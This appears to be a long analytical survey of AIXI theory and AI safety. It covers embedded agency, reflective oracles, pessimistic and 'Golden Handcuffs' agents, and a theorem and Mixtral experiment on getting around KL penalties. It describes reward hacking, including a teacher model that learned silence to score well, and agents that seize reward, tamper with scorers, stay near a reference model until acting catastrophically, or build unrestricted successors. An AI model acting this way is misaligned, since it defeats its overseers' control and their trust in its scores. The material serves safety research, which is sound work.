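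A defender of AIXI can reply that experience makes the rule simple to specify. Trainers could lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil. They could also hold a magnet to one of its fuses, let it observe that its right arm slows down, and continue with other harmless experiments until it had an accurate model of its hardware. Solomonoff induction generalises extremely well, so after learning about eight dangers, AIXI should recognise a ninth. AIXI can also represent some kinds of damage without knowing that it has a body. For example, the computable environments it considers include one in which, after a blow to the circuit, the command for "left" moves the arm to the right.

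Bensinger replied that some dangers give no warning, and that trainers can't punish every approach to a cliff if they want a robot to rescue climbers. He argued that the agent would learn what its trainers consider deadly, and could predict that they would overlook an unusual threat. It might also notice that punishment comes only when a hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there. And it would learn little from experiments on its memory if they made it forget the experiments.

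The defender also suggested that AIXI could predict its own death by extrapolation, just as a good predictor given 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 would predict 2 and then perhaps zeros forever. Bensinger answered that a robot's experience looks nothing like such a regular series, and that every punishment in its past eventually stopped.

One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* proposed putting several copies of AIXI*tl* in a room with mirrors and letting each read the others' inputs. If an anvil then destroyed one copy, the survivors would receive garbage from it and might infer that they should avoid anvils. Another reader objected that destroying one copy doesn't interrupt the next copy's input, because the next copy just receives a new percept. A parent added that, without supervision, their children would have been maimed or killed by this kind of mistake long ago.

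Nobody can calculate program lengths for a real robot's experience, so the argument about them settles little. Training might well keep AIXI away from anvils by teaching it that they lead to low reward, but AIXI would still have no hypothesis in which an anvil damages the process that chooses its actions.

### Agents that their environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. The first is a space-embedded agent, whose code and memory are inside the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it gets. This agent can predict that people will give it new sensors or better code, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. However, a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program.

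A space-time-embedded agent loses that machine too, because the environment does all the computing. Actions and observations disappear from the formula:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, which may be at most $l$ bits long, and $\pi_t$ is what those bits have become by step $t$. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ scores the sequence of states so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The only choice left is which bits the programmers put into the world at the start.

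Orseau and Ring illustrated this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and one pattern inside the patch is its "heart". The score is 1 for each step the heart survives and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may need sophisticated ways to detect and avoid gliders.

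This agent can die, and it can't use more computing power than its world provides. It also needn't represent the score. Programmers use the score to pick the best patch, but the patch needn't describe a heart or include a wish to protect it. This is a reason to doubt that a highly capable machine will have an explicit goal. RL post-training is similar, because the score there also selects behaviour from outside the model.

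But the formula offers little help in finding such a program. Orseau and Ring admitted that they lacked insight into $\rho$, the universe we live in. They avoided the puzzles of an agent reasoning about itself by scoring every possible program and taking the best, however it handles self-reference. To Wyeth and Hutter, this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

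The puzzles arise again when someone tries to design the agent's reasoning. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on an agent that rewrites itself and treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In their formal-logic model, a naive design can put off an important task forever. Today's version leaves the task to tomorrow's because it can prove that some later version will do it, and every later version reasons the same way. Stricter rules create the opposite problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, in which the agent can't approve even a safe successor that reasons as it does.

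### Agents that can model one another

Two agents in the same world face a related difficulty, because each is part of the other's environment. A Bayesian agent, which updates weights on hypotheses as AIXI does, usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts, and two such agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can fail. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player has a correct hypothesis about the other. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last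 move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider. Adding it changes the other player's best reply, which may then be missing too. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solved the problem for a very large class of strategies by using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that a program can use to find out whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$.

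A program can be written to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program outputs 0, and if it always answers "no", the program outputs 1, so either fixed answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer. The oracle may also randomise when a program never produces an output.

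Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to build a class that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs over the class. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor had already used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Such an agent can give weight to worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. The oracle is also limit computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settle on the right ones, although nobody can tell from the answers when they have settled.

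This closes the gap in AIXI's hypotheses, but it doesn't make the agent learn well. An agent may still never try a harmless action because it believes the action is a trap, as with AIXI's dogmatic priors. Leike and colleagues showed that agents using Thompson sampling, which act on hypotheses drawn at random, do converge to a state where none can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy. This holds even in games whose rules they don't know at the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, develops the same approach and uses it to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. These agents still have unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat the prospect of improving itself.

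### Agents that predict their own actions

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have the same programs predict both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Many theorists had assumed this approach would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it, so they wrote one.

Joint AIXI's actions become evidence about the world, because programs that predicted those actions gain weight. This can spoil its predictions even in a trivial environment. Suppose each action is a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero. Under AIXI's own mixture, that probability never falls below a fixed positive level.

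The sequence has to be one that no program can generate. AIXI-like agents choose their actions by an incomputable rule, so joint AIXI could conceivably produce such a sequence, but it might never choose that particular one. Whether joint AIXI behaves well in practice is unknown. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial fix, which is to rescale Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 instead of less than 1. The agent then learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance.

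Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) built a larger theory on the same idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions and everything else. One of these hypotheses can therefore be a universe in which a blow to a computer changes the agent's later choices. If the agent forecasts that it would act at random after the blow and earn a reward of 0.2 per step instead of 0.9, it has a reason to avoid the blow. It still needs evidence that the blow would have this effect, so Bensinger's question about how it would learn of the danger remains.

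Predicting itself also changes how the agent treats others like it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who takes the opponent's choice as fixed always does better by defecting. But if the agent believes its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability $s$, cooperating is worth $3s$ and defecting is worth $s + 5(1-s)$, so cooperating is better when $s$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of one AI could easily be that confident. Simplicity weights make such beliefs more probable, because if one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies needs only a few more, while one with two unrelated agents may need 2,000.

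This reasoning treats a choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, even though the choice doesn't cause their behaviour. Philosophers call it evidential decision theory, and many reject it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, if the true universe is among its hypotheses. The beliefs must meet further conditions to reflect the agents' real similarities.

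They satisfy the proviso in two ways, each with a drawback. Reflective oracles let the agent plan over an unlimited future, but they arbitrarily distribute the probability of programs that never produce an answer, which distorts the preference for simple hypotheses. A new oracle, which answers questions only about the agent's own predictor, preserves that preference but lets the agent plan only a limited number of steps ahead. No real computer could implement either oracle.

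### Networks trained on text about computers

Meulemans and colleagues offer their agent as a model for AI systems built on large pretrained networks, because these networks also predict actions and percepts together. The definition of a token predictor does not place the source of its output outside the world.

The pretraining text also contains information that AIXI would have to learn by risky experiment. It describes power cuts, broken servers, brain injuries and language models, including earlier models in the network's own family. Bensinger argued that people learn about their own mortality by seeing others die and regarding themselves as similar, and that AIXI can't make this inference. A network trained on human text at least has the information needed to make it. Given a story in which someone smashes the only computer running an AI, the network will usually predict that the AI stops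 working.

Predicting the story correctly doesn't guarantee that a deployed system will apply the lesson to the computer it runs on. The text also contains fiction in which machines survive their own destruction. The same knowledge can also make a system more dangerous. Bensinger thought a Cartesian agent, even one that avoided volcanoes, wouldn't get far at improving itself, and so was unlikely to become a superintelligence, whether hostile or friendly. A network that can describe its own weights, servers and source code doesn't have that limitation.

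### Whether gradual progress makes the problem smaller

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026), Cole Wyeth writes that the objections about embedded agency may matter less if AI improves gradually. Theorists had worried about a machine that rewrites its own reasoning and must prove that its successor is trustworthy. Self-improvement now looks to Wyeth more like faster software engineering, and the Löbian obstacle to such proofs hasn't mattered in the way people expected. Engineers can test a new version without first proving that it is trustworthy.

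In a comment below the essay, he considers the possibility that a trained system becomes superintelligent, recognises that it is embedded in the world, and stops caring about reward because reward is only another part of physics. He takes this possibility less seriously than he once did, but says his remaining confusion seems to be partly about embedded agency.

Researchers in agent foundations, which studies such questions from first principles, see the flaw as structural. Bensinger argued that more data or computing power wouldn't remove it, because an agent whose hypotheses are all about its own inputs can't properly represent, or care about, a world that continues without it. If programmers corrected each bad behaviour as it appeared, the agent would still depend on them to foresee every threat. He conceded that he had only outlined an alternative, an agent that looks for simple universes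 likely to contain something like itself.

Trained networks weaken his case in one respect, since they acquire a picture of a world with computers in it without anyone solving the theoretical problem. Wyeth's case depends on people continuing to test each new version before that version builds the next. If AI systems came to redesign themselves faster than people could check the results, how an agent should reason about its successors would again be a practical question.

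## Safer versions of AIXI, and whether their guarantees carry over

Nobody can list everything a reward maximiser must avoid in the real world. Some theorists have therefore looked for ways to make an ideal agent cautious about anything new, so that it also avoids disasters its designers never thought of. They have proved strong guarantees for such agents, but the proofs rely on assumptions that trained systems may not meet.

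### Planning for a bad case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from an agent that puts weights on many models of the world and updates them as AIXI does. At each step the agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share $\beta$, for example 95%.
2. It works out the expected reward of each plan in every model it has kept, and takes the lowest of these figures as the plan's value.
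3. It picks the plan with the highest value on this pessimistic measure.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn there. If this exceeds the value of its own plan by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if its own best plan is worth zero.

Suppose three models have weights of 90%, 6% and 4%. A familiar plan earns 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 in them, and a new plan earns 0.9, 0.7 and 0. An agent that averages, like AIXI, expects about 0.85 from the new plan and 0.60 from the familiar one, so it takes the new one. With $\beta$ at 95%, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models and also takes the new plan, because its worst case is 0.7 and the familiar plan's is 0.6. With $\beta$ at 98%, it keeps all three models. The new plan's worst case is then 0 and the familiar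 plan's is 0.5, so it takes the familiar one.

An agent like this rarely tries anything new, so it relies on the mentor to explore. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

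Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before. For each one, the agent's models include a copy of the true world in which reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. The copy and the true model make the same predictions until then, so experience can't lower the copy's weight relative to the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the copy, the agent values any plan that causes the event at zero, so it chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used the same threat of zero reward to make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy, while here it makes the agent avoid causing unprecedented events. Designers don't need to be able to define or recognise the event, but the agent's models must have enough computing time to detect it.

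The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. The theorem limits the probability of a violation to $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w)$, where $w$ is the starting weight of the true model and $c_E$ is the copy's weight divided by the true model's. If the rule about the event adds 20 bits to the program, $c_E$ is about one in a million. Even if $w$ is 1/2, limiting the risk to 1% means the agent must keep models covering all but about five billionths of its total weight. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

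### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar caution from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of normal rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme that, by its hypotheses, might bring a reward of $-L$.

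The agent hands over to a mentor whenever the value of its best plan falls to $-1$ or below, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 has value 1. If it assigns probability $p$ to receiving a reward of $-L$ from now on, its best plan has a value of at most $1-(L+1)p$. A risk of about 0.2% is therefore enough to trigger the handover when $L = 1{,}000$, as is a risk of about two in a million when $L$ is a million.

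This risk rises when something new happens. The universal prior includes hypotheses in which reward becomes $-L$ as soon as some condition is first met, and no past experience counts against them. The shorter the program that recognises the condition, the more weight the hypothesis has. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a program of $K(E)$ bits can decide whether an event $E$ has just occurred, and

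$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

then the optimising part of the agent never causes $E$ until one of the mentors has done so. $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Each additional bit in the event's description doubles the $L$ required. The limit they prove on the expected number of safety handovers also grows in proportion to $L$, so protection against more complicated events may require more supervision.

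The agent also hands control to mentors at random, so that it can learn from them. Excluding mentors that the agent almost never consults, the expected number of steps, out of the first $T$, at which its prospects are worse than the best mentor's by more than a fixed margin grows at most slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. The share of time under mentors approaches zero, but slowly. With the settings in the theorem, and each step's reward counting 0.99 times as much as the one before, random handovers alone put mentors in charge about 70% of the time around step one million and about 26% around step one billion.

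The guarantee depends on the mentors, who may be people or trusted AI systems. They must always know a safe action, though they don't have to recognise every dangerous one. They must also be available whenever the agent hands over control, including in situations its earlier actions created. With several mentors, the agent avoids only what all of them avoid, so a single reckless mentor can remove the protection.

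Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. Their agent is incomputable, and it treats good and bad novelty alike. It wouldn't cure a disease, for example, if the cure would be a simple, unprecedented event that no mentor could bring about. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* accepts pessimism as a way to make limited agents safer, but argues that more should be possible, since people grow up to be nice without deferring to someone all their lives.

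### How an agent can get around a KL penalty

Companies already use a simpler form of caution when they train language models, the KL penalty that keeps a network close to its reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances reward against this penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

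Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the reference model's probability for output $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one strange output has a reference probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while all other outputs earn 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its probability rises only to about 1 in 7,000. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the network produces it almost every time. An output with a reference probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but a network that exponentiates scores to get its probabilities never assigns zero.

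Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how an agent penalised for departing from a reference model that imitates trusted people can still do something those people never would. Even if they would never take a certain action, the imitator remains uncertain about this and gives the action a small probability. The agent can therefore take the action while staying close enough to the imitator to avoid a large penalty.

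Such behaviour can use few bits of the agent's allowance for departing from the imitator. Suppose that in a new situation the imitator gives a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, to the people adopting some simple rule and keeping to it. An agent that adopts the rule uses about 20 bits, and only once, because as it acts on the rule, the imitator gives a higher probability to the rule being in force and soon predicts the agent's actions correctly. Over 10,000 tokens, even a seemingly strict allowance of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 100 bits, five times what the switch uses.

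The theorem makes this precise for an imitator based on Solomonoff induction. For every hypothesis about how people behave, the imitator also considers a twin that agrees with it until some event $E$ occurs and then pursues reward. The twin's program is longer by at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \ \text{bits}.$$

$K(U)$ is the length of the program for the agent's utility function, and it is very small if the function just adds up rewards. $K(E)$ is the length of the program that recognises the event $E$. A search program uses the product $v\,\xi$ to tell when it has found a policy worth more than a target $v$, and $d$ is a small constant. Before $E$ happens, no data can distinguish the twins from the originals, so the twins hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight. After $E$, the agent can therefore pursue nearly maximal reward while using at most $\Delta$ bits in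 total.

This formula doesn't depend on the amount of training data. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Even reaching a time step whose number has a short description counts as such an event. The agent can behave like the imitator until one of these events occurs, and save its allowance until then.

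The theorem proves only that a policy with high reward and a low penalty exists. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on the earlier argument that an agent gets nearly maximal reward in the long run by seizing control of the reward.

Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any set of outcomes. If trainers limited it to 0.01, the agent could follow a catastrophic plan up to 1% of the time, even if the policy it was compared with perfectly imitated people who would never follow such a plan.

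### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. A small network scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher received this score as reward. Episodes ended at 256 tokens. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, so they instead gave the agent a total allowance of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for each episode.

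The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Silent exchanges used few tokens, so an episode could fit more of them and therefore more rewards. The teacher used much of its allowance early on to establish the pattern, after which staying silent used little more. With an allowance of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. An allowance of 10 nats was too small for that change, and the teacher stayed silent less consistently.

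An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of that behaviour. When they doubled the episode length without raising the total allowance, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. With the language model GPT-3.5-turbo as judge, the original model's teaching won 89% of comparisons against the 20-nat agent's and 85% against the 10-nat agent's.

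The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that isn't human while incurring little penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. The experiment was also small. They trained only one layer on top of Mixtral's internal activity to choose the teacher's words, and they report results from six runs, having discarded a seventh that learned to collect much less reward.

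As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks for help. As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator. A group of separately trained networks might work, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible.

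Later theory has added to the result without overturning it. Marklund and colleagues' theorem in favour of restrained agents is consistent with it, since a tight enough KL limit would rule out even a 20-bit switch. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent provides the protection that the KL penalty did not. If short programs describe the mentors and $L$ is large enough, the agent never takes an action that no mentor would take.

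### AIXI Labs and the claim of convergence

In July 2026 Wyeth, Ebtekar and others announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation with Hutter as research director. It aims to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could destroy humanity, partly by building a theory of learning that explains modern networks and makes surprising predictions about them. It also plans to turn cautious variants of AIXI into working safeguards for agents based on language models, and then try to break those safeguards.

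In the announcement, the founders say they believe that RL agents which keep learning and plan over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful, but that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. They don't know how closely such agents would approach AIXI, how limits on computing affect a network's preference for simple explanations, or how to model an agent that reasons about improving itself. Wyeth provisionally holds a weaker view, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

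They think working safeguards are plausible only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. Wyeth now thinks superintelligence may arrive quite soon, partly because his earlier view of what language models couldn't do had mostly failed to predict events. When a reader feared that the work would speed up the building of AIXI-like machines, a member of the group replied that they would, if anything, argue against RL training that made language models more like AIXI.

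Ebtekar and Cohen give one reason to expect cautious designs to transfer to neural networks. They cite recent research suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction, and a 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues that trained pessimism into networks in a different context. But the safety proofs rely on the agent giving weight to hypotheses in which an unprecedented event ruins everything, and a network can predict ordinary text very well without doing so. The Golden Handcuffs agent also maximises expected reward whenever a mentor isn't in charge. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth accepts that anyone who wants to carry over safety plans for AIXI must ask whether trained systems robustly try to maximise reward.

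### The objection that reward is a signal

A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that theorists can define a series of long-horizon agents that approaches AIXI. The commenter saw little reason to believe, however, that real systems will approach AIXI as companies use popular methods to train them for longer tasks.

According to the objection, developers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want and will change the training if the signal stops working, whereas AIXI's problem is to collect as much reward as possible, whatever the reward was for. On this view, the 2022 argument that advanced agents will intervene in their reward is correct but unsurprising, because it concerns learners whose problem never required reward to reflect what people want.

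The commenter thought a better model would be an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person whose goals it doesn't know, and learns about those goals from what the person does. The 2022 paper argues that even this machine could go wrong once it understood that all its evidence reaches it through hardware. The commenter replied that people understand this about their own senses and still learn what others want. The commenter also thought it strange to combine a perfect learner with a very crude signal from the human. *The hard core of alignment* gives a less hopeful view of assistance games, because they require a precise account of how human behaviour departs from perfect rationality.

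Companies have settled on pretraining followed by RL in episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. According to the commenter, they keep using this combination because it lets them convey what they want through the reward. People can judge a short episode fairly easily, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how a network will generalise from the scores. If the commenter is right, developers would have reason to lengthen the episodes only while they could still convey what they wanted.

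This is a good reason to doubt that today's methods lead automatically to AIXI, but it assumes that developers will notice when the signal fails. An agent that behaved well to get reward would give them little warning. *The hard core of alignment* adds that its author knows of no way to build superintelligence without training on long and varied tasks. It also says that a system that performed equally well but pursued something stranger than reward would be no more reassuring.

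The objection is also weaker against the KL-penalty result than against the convergence claim. The Mixtral teacher that learned to stay silent was trained in episodes of 256 tokens, with no lifelong plan and no control over its reward. The student's positive words were meant to indicate good teaching, but the teacher learned an easy way to score well without it.

The commenter suggested testing the practical claim by building a series of agents, starting with short episodes, as companies do now. Each agent would be better than the last at working out what a person wants, until a final, more capable one ignored the person's signals as AIXI would.

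## Arguments that networks trained on text would behave differently

Companies might build very capable systems that never resemble AIXI. Several arguments for this start from how gradient descent changes a network, first when it learns to predict documents and later when trainers score its outputs. They apply most directly to older expectations that an advanced AI would pursue its reward signal literally and have concepts and motives foreign to people.

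### Prediction with no stake in the outcome

AIXI chooses each action for the reward it expects to follow. In pretraining, by contrast, the network's predictions don't change the documents it is trained on, so the loss never depends on what those predictions cause.

In ordinary pretraining, a network gains nothing by steering towards predictable text. Suppose two continuations of a sentence are equally likely. A network that gives each a probability of 1/2 has an average loss of 1 bit. If it gives one of them 0.99, its average loss rises to about 3.3 bits, because the other one comes next half the time. If trainers instead drew the next token from the network's own probabilities and scored the network on that token, the favoured continuation would come next 99% of the time, and the average loss would fall to about 0.08 bits. Under that scheme, a network could improve its score by steering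 towards predictable text.

On what is often called the simulator view, a pretrained network is more like the laws of physics, which govern objects and people alike, than like an agent. The network can continue a weather report or a dialogue between a smuggler and a customs officer, and it will write the smuggler's arrest as readily as his escape. Any goals belong to the characters, who exist only within the text, and the same text can include several characters with opposing goals.

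This would make a pretrained network differ from a reward maximiser in several ways. The people in documents rarely pursue their goals well, so a better predictor reproduces their mistakes more faithfully and needn't become a better planner. If a character would order tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%, the network minimises log loss by assigning exactly those probabilities, so its samples will include both drinks. A system rewarded for each correct guess would always choose tea. An agent with the goal of predicting accurately would have reasons to look for easier text, improve itself and stay switched on. Pretraining doesn't reinforce any of these behaviours, because the effects of an output never feed back into the loss.

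The argument concerns the pressures in pretraining and doesn't limit what a network can write. A network writing as a character who plans to avoid shutdown may produce working commands that a surrounding program then runs.

### Predicting people and thinking like them

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a network which imitates people need not work much as they do. (GPT is OpenAI's series of token predictors.) Its example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by those primes. Multiplying two primes is easy, but a network that has to predict the primes after seeing the product must factor it. If the primes have 100 digits, a network that can't factor has a loss of about 324 bits on the first of them, while one that can factor has almost no loss.

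Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, and a writer may have spent hours on a verse that the network must predict word by word. Yudkowsky also distinguished predicting human errors from making them, since an actress who can guess which mistakes a particular person will make isn't necessarily prone to those mistakes. He concluded that the networks' training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking the way humans do.

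Commenters on the post generally accepted that a network can keep lowering its log loss by improving beyond human ability, but some disputed the post's other claims. The lowest conceivable loss is weak evidence of the loss that a particular network, with limited size and training, will reach. One commenter objected that the post doesn't justify going from a fact about the training task to the title's claim about what the network is. The same commenter thought the question was becoming academic, since developers now also train networks on synthetic data and human feedback.

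*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that an AI predicts the next token on the same level that a person predicts the next item of sense data, and that on other levels neither is well described as a predictor. If this is right, we can't infer from the training task alone that a network lacks goals or that it thinks like a human. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against the inference that human-sounding text comes from a human-like process.

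### Reward as a change to the weights

RL post-training scores outputs by what they achieve, so the argument from pretraining no longer applies. The best-known argument about this stage is AI safety researcher Alex Turner's 2022 claim that "reward is not the optimization target". *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* calls this the popular objection to treating trained systems as reward maximisers. Turner argues that the update rule uses the reward but doesn't require the network to value it.

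A very small model shows how this can happen. Let a network either complete a task or do something else, and let the probability that it completes the task be

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w_T x_T + w_R x_R .$$

Here $x_T$ is how strongly the network represents the task and $x_R$ is how strongly it represents the prospect of reward. The weights $w_T$ and $w_R$ determine how far each influences the choice. If the network completes the task and receives reward $R$, a policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

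$$\Delta w_T = \eta R\,(1-p)\,x_T, \qquad \Delta w_R = \eta R\,(1-p)\,x_R .$$

Start with both weights at zero, so that $p = 1/2$, and take $R = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. If the network represents the task with strength 1 and doesn't represent reward at all, $w_T$ rises by 0.05 and $w_R$ stays at zero. After enough repetitions the network completes the task almost every time, and $w_R$ is still zero. Reward has done all the training without becoming a goal. (In a real network, training also changes what the network represents, so $x_R$ need not stay at zero.)

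Updates of this kind also reinforce only what the network has done. If the network would tamper with its scorer once in a trillion attempts and training consists of a hundred million attempts, the chance that it ever tampers during training is about 1 in 10,000. Until it does, no update rewards tampering. Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement-learning method will find the policy with the most reward, but they typically assume that the agent tries every option often enough. Real agents can't do this safely, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed for worlds with traps.

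Training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanied reward in training. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main aim. A robot that already cared about tidying rooms might even have a reason not to press its own reward button, if it could foresee that doing so would train it to press more and tidy less.

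*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates Turner's claim more narrowly, as the claim that a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximise its reward function. This follows from the update rule, but the rule doesn't show how likely reward seeking is. Reward hacking doesn't show this either, because a coding model that copies the expected test answers into its program may be seeking a high score or may simply have learned to make tests pass.

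### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

The small model gives a different result if the network already represents reward when RL begins. Human text discusses rewards, scores and graders, so $x_R$ may be well above zero in a network pretrained on it. Suppose $x_R$ is 1, and the network completes 100 kinds of task once each, with a separate task weight for each kind. Each task weight rises only once, by at most 0.05, while the reward weight rises every time and reaches about 2.2. This weight alone would make the network succeed about 90% of the time on a new kind of task.

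Wyeth expects something similar as training becomes longer and more varied. AI companies want their systems to work on tasks that take weeks and to keep learning as they go. Such a system would probably receive many reward-based updates during one task, and a competent one could tell from them how well it was doing. Developers might also state the reward in the system's context, which would help with steering. Wyeth thinks this "sounds an awful lot like AIXI". By then, training would have pushed the system to get reward, and to do almost nothing else, across a very wide range of tasks.

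A reply in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that meta-learning makes Turner's claim fail even for the methods he had in mind. A network trained on many tasks can learn an inner procedure that lets it keep learning while its weights stay fixed. Cohen's player of unfamiliar video games would need such a procedure to work out what produces the score, and training will favour networks that do this well.

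However, varied tasks may all come with instructions as well as reward. If the network represents "do what the instructions ask" as strongly as it represents reward, both weights receive identical updates and end up at about 1.45 after the 100 tasks. The weights diverge only when following the instructions and getting the reward require different actions. Each time a scorer accepts a shortcut that the instructions forbid, the update strengthens reward seeking and weakens obedience. In this model, variety makes the network rely on something general, but flawed scoring makes reward seeking stronger than obedience.

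### Motives that come with the text

An AIXI agent that could read the whole web would learn a lot about people without coming to share any of their aims, because it would treat what it read only as evidence about what leads to reward. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). An observer with no social instincts sees Ahmed standing in a queue, and learns that he gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. This gives the observer a reason to join the queue only if it already wants ice cream.

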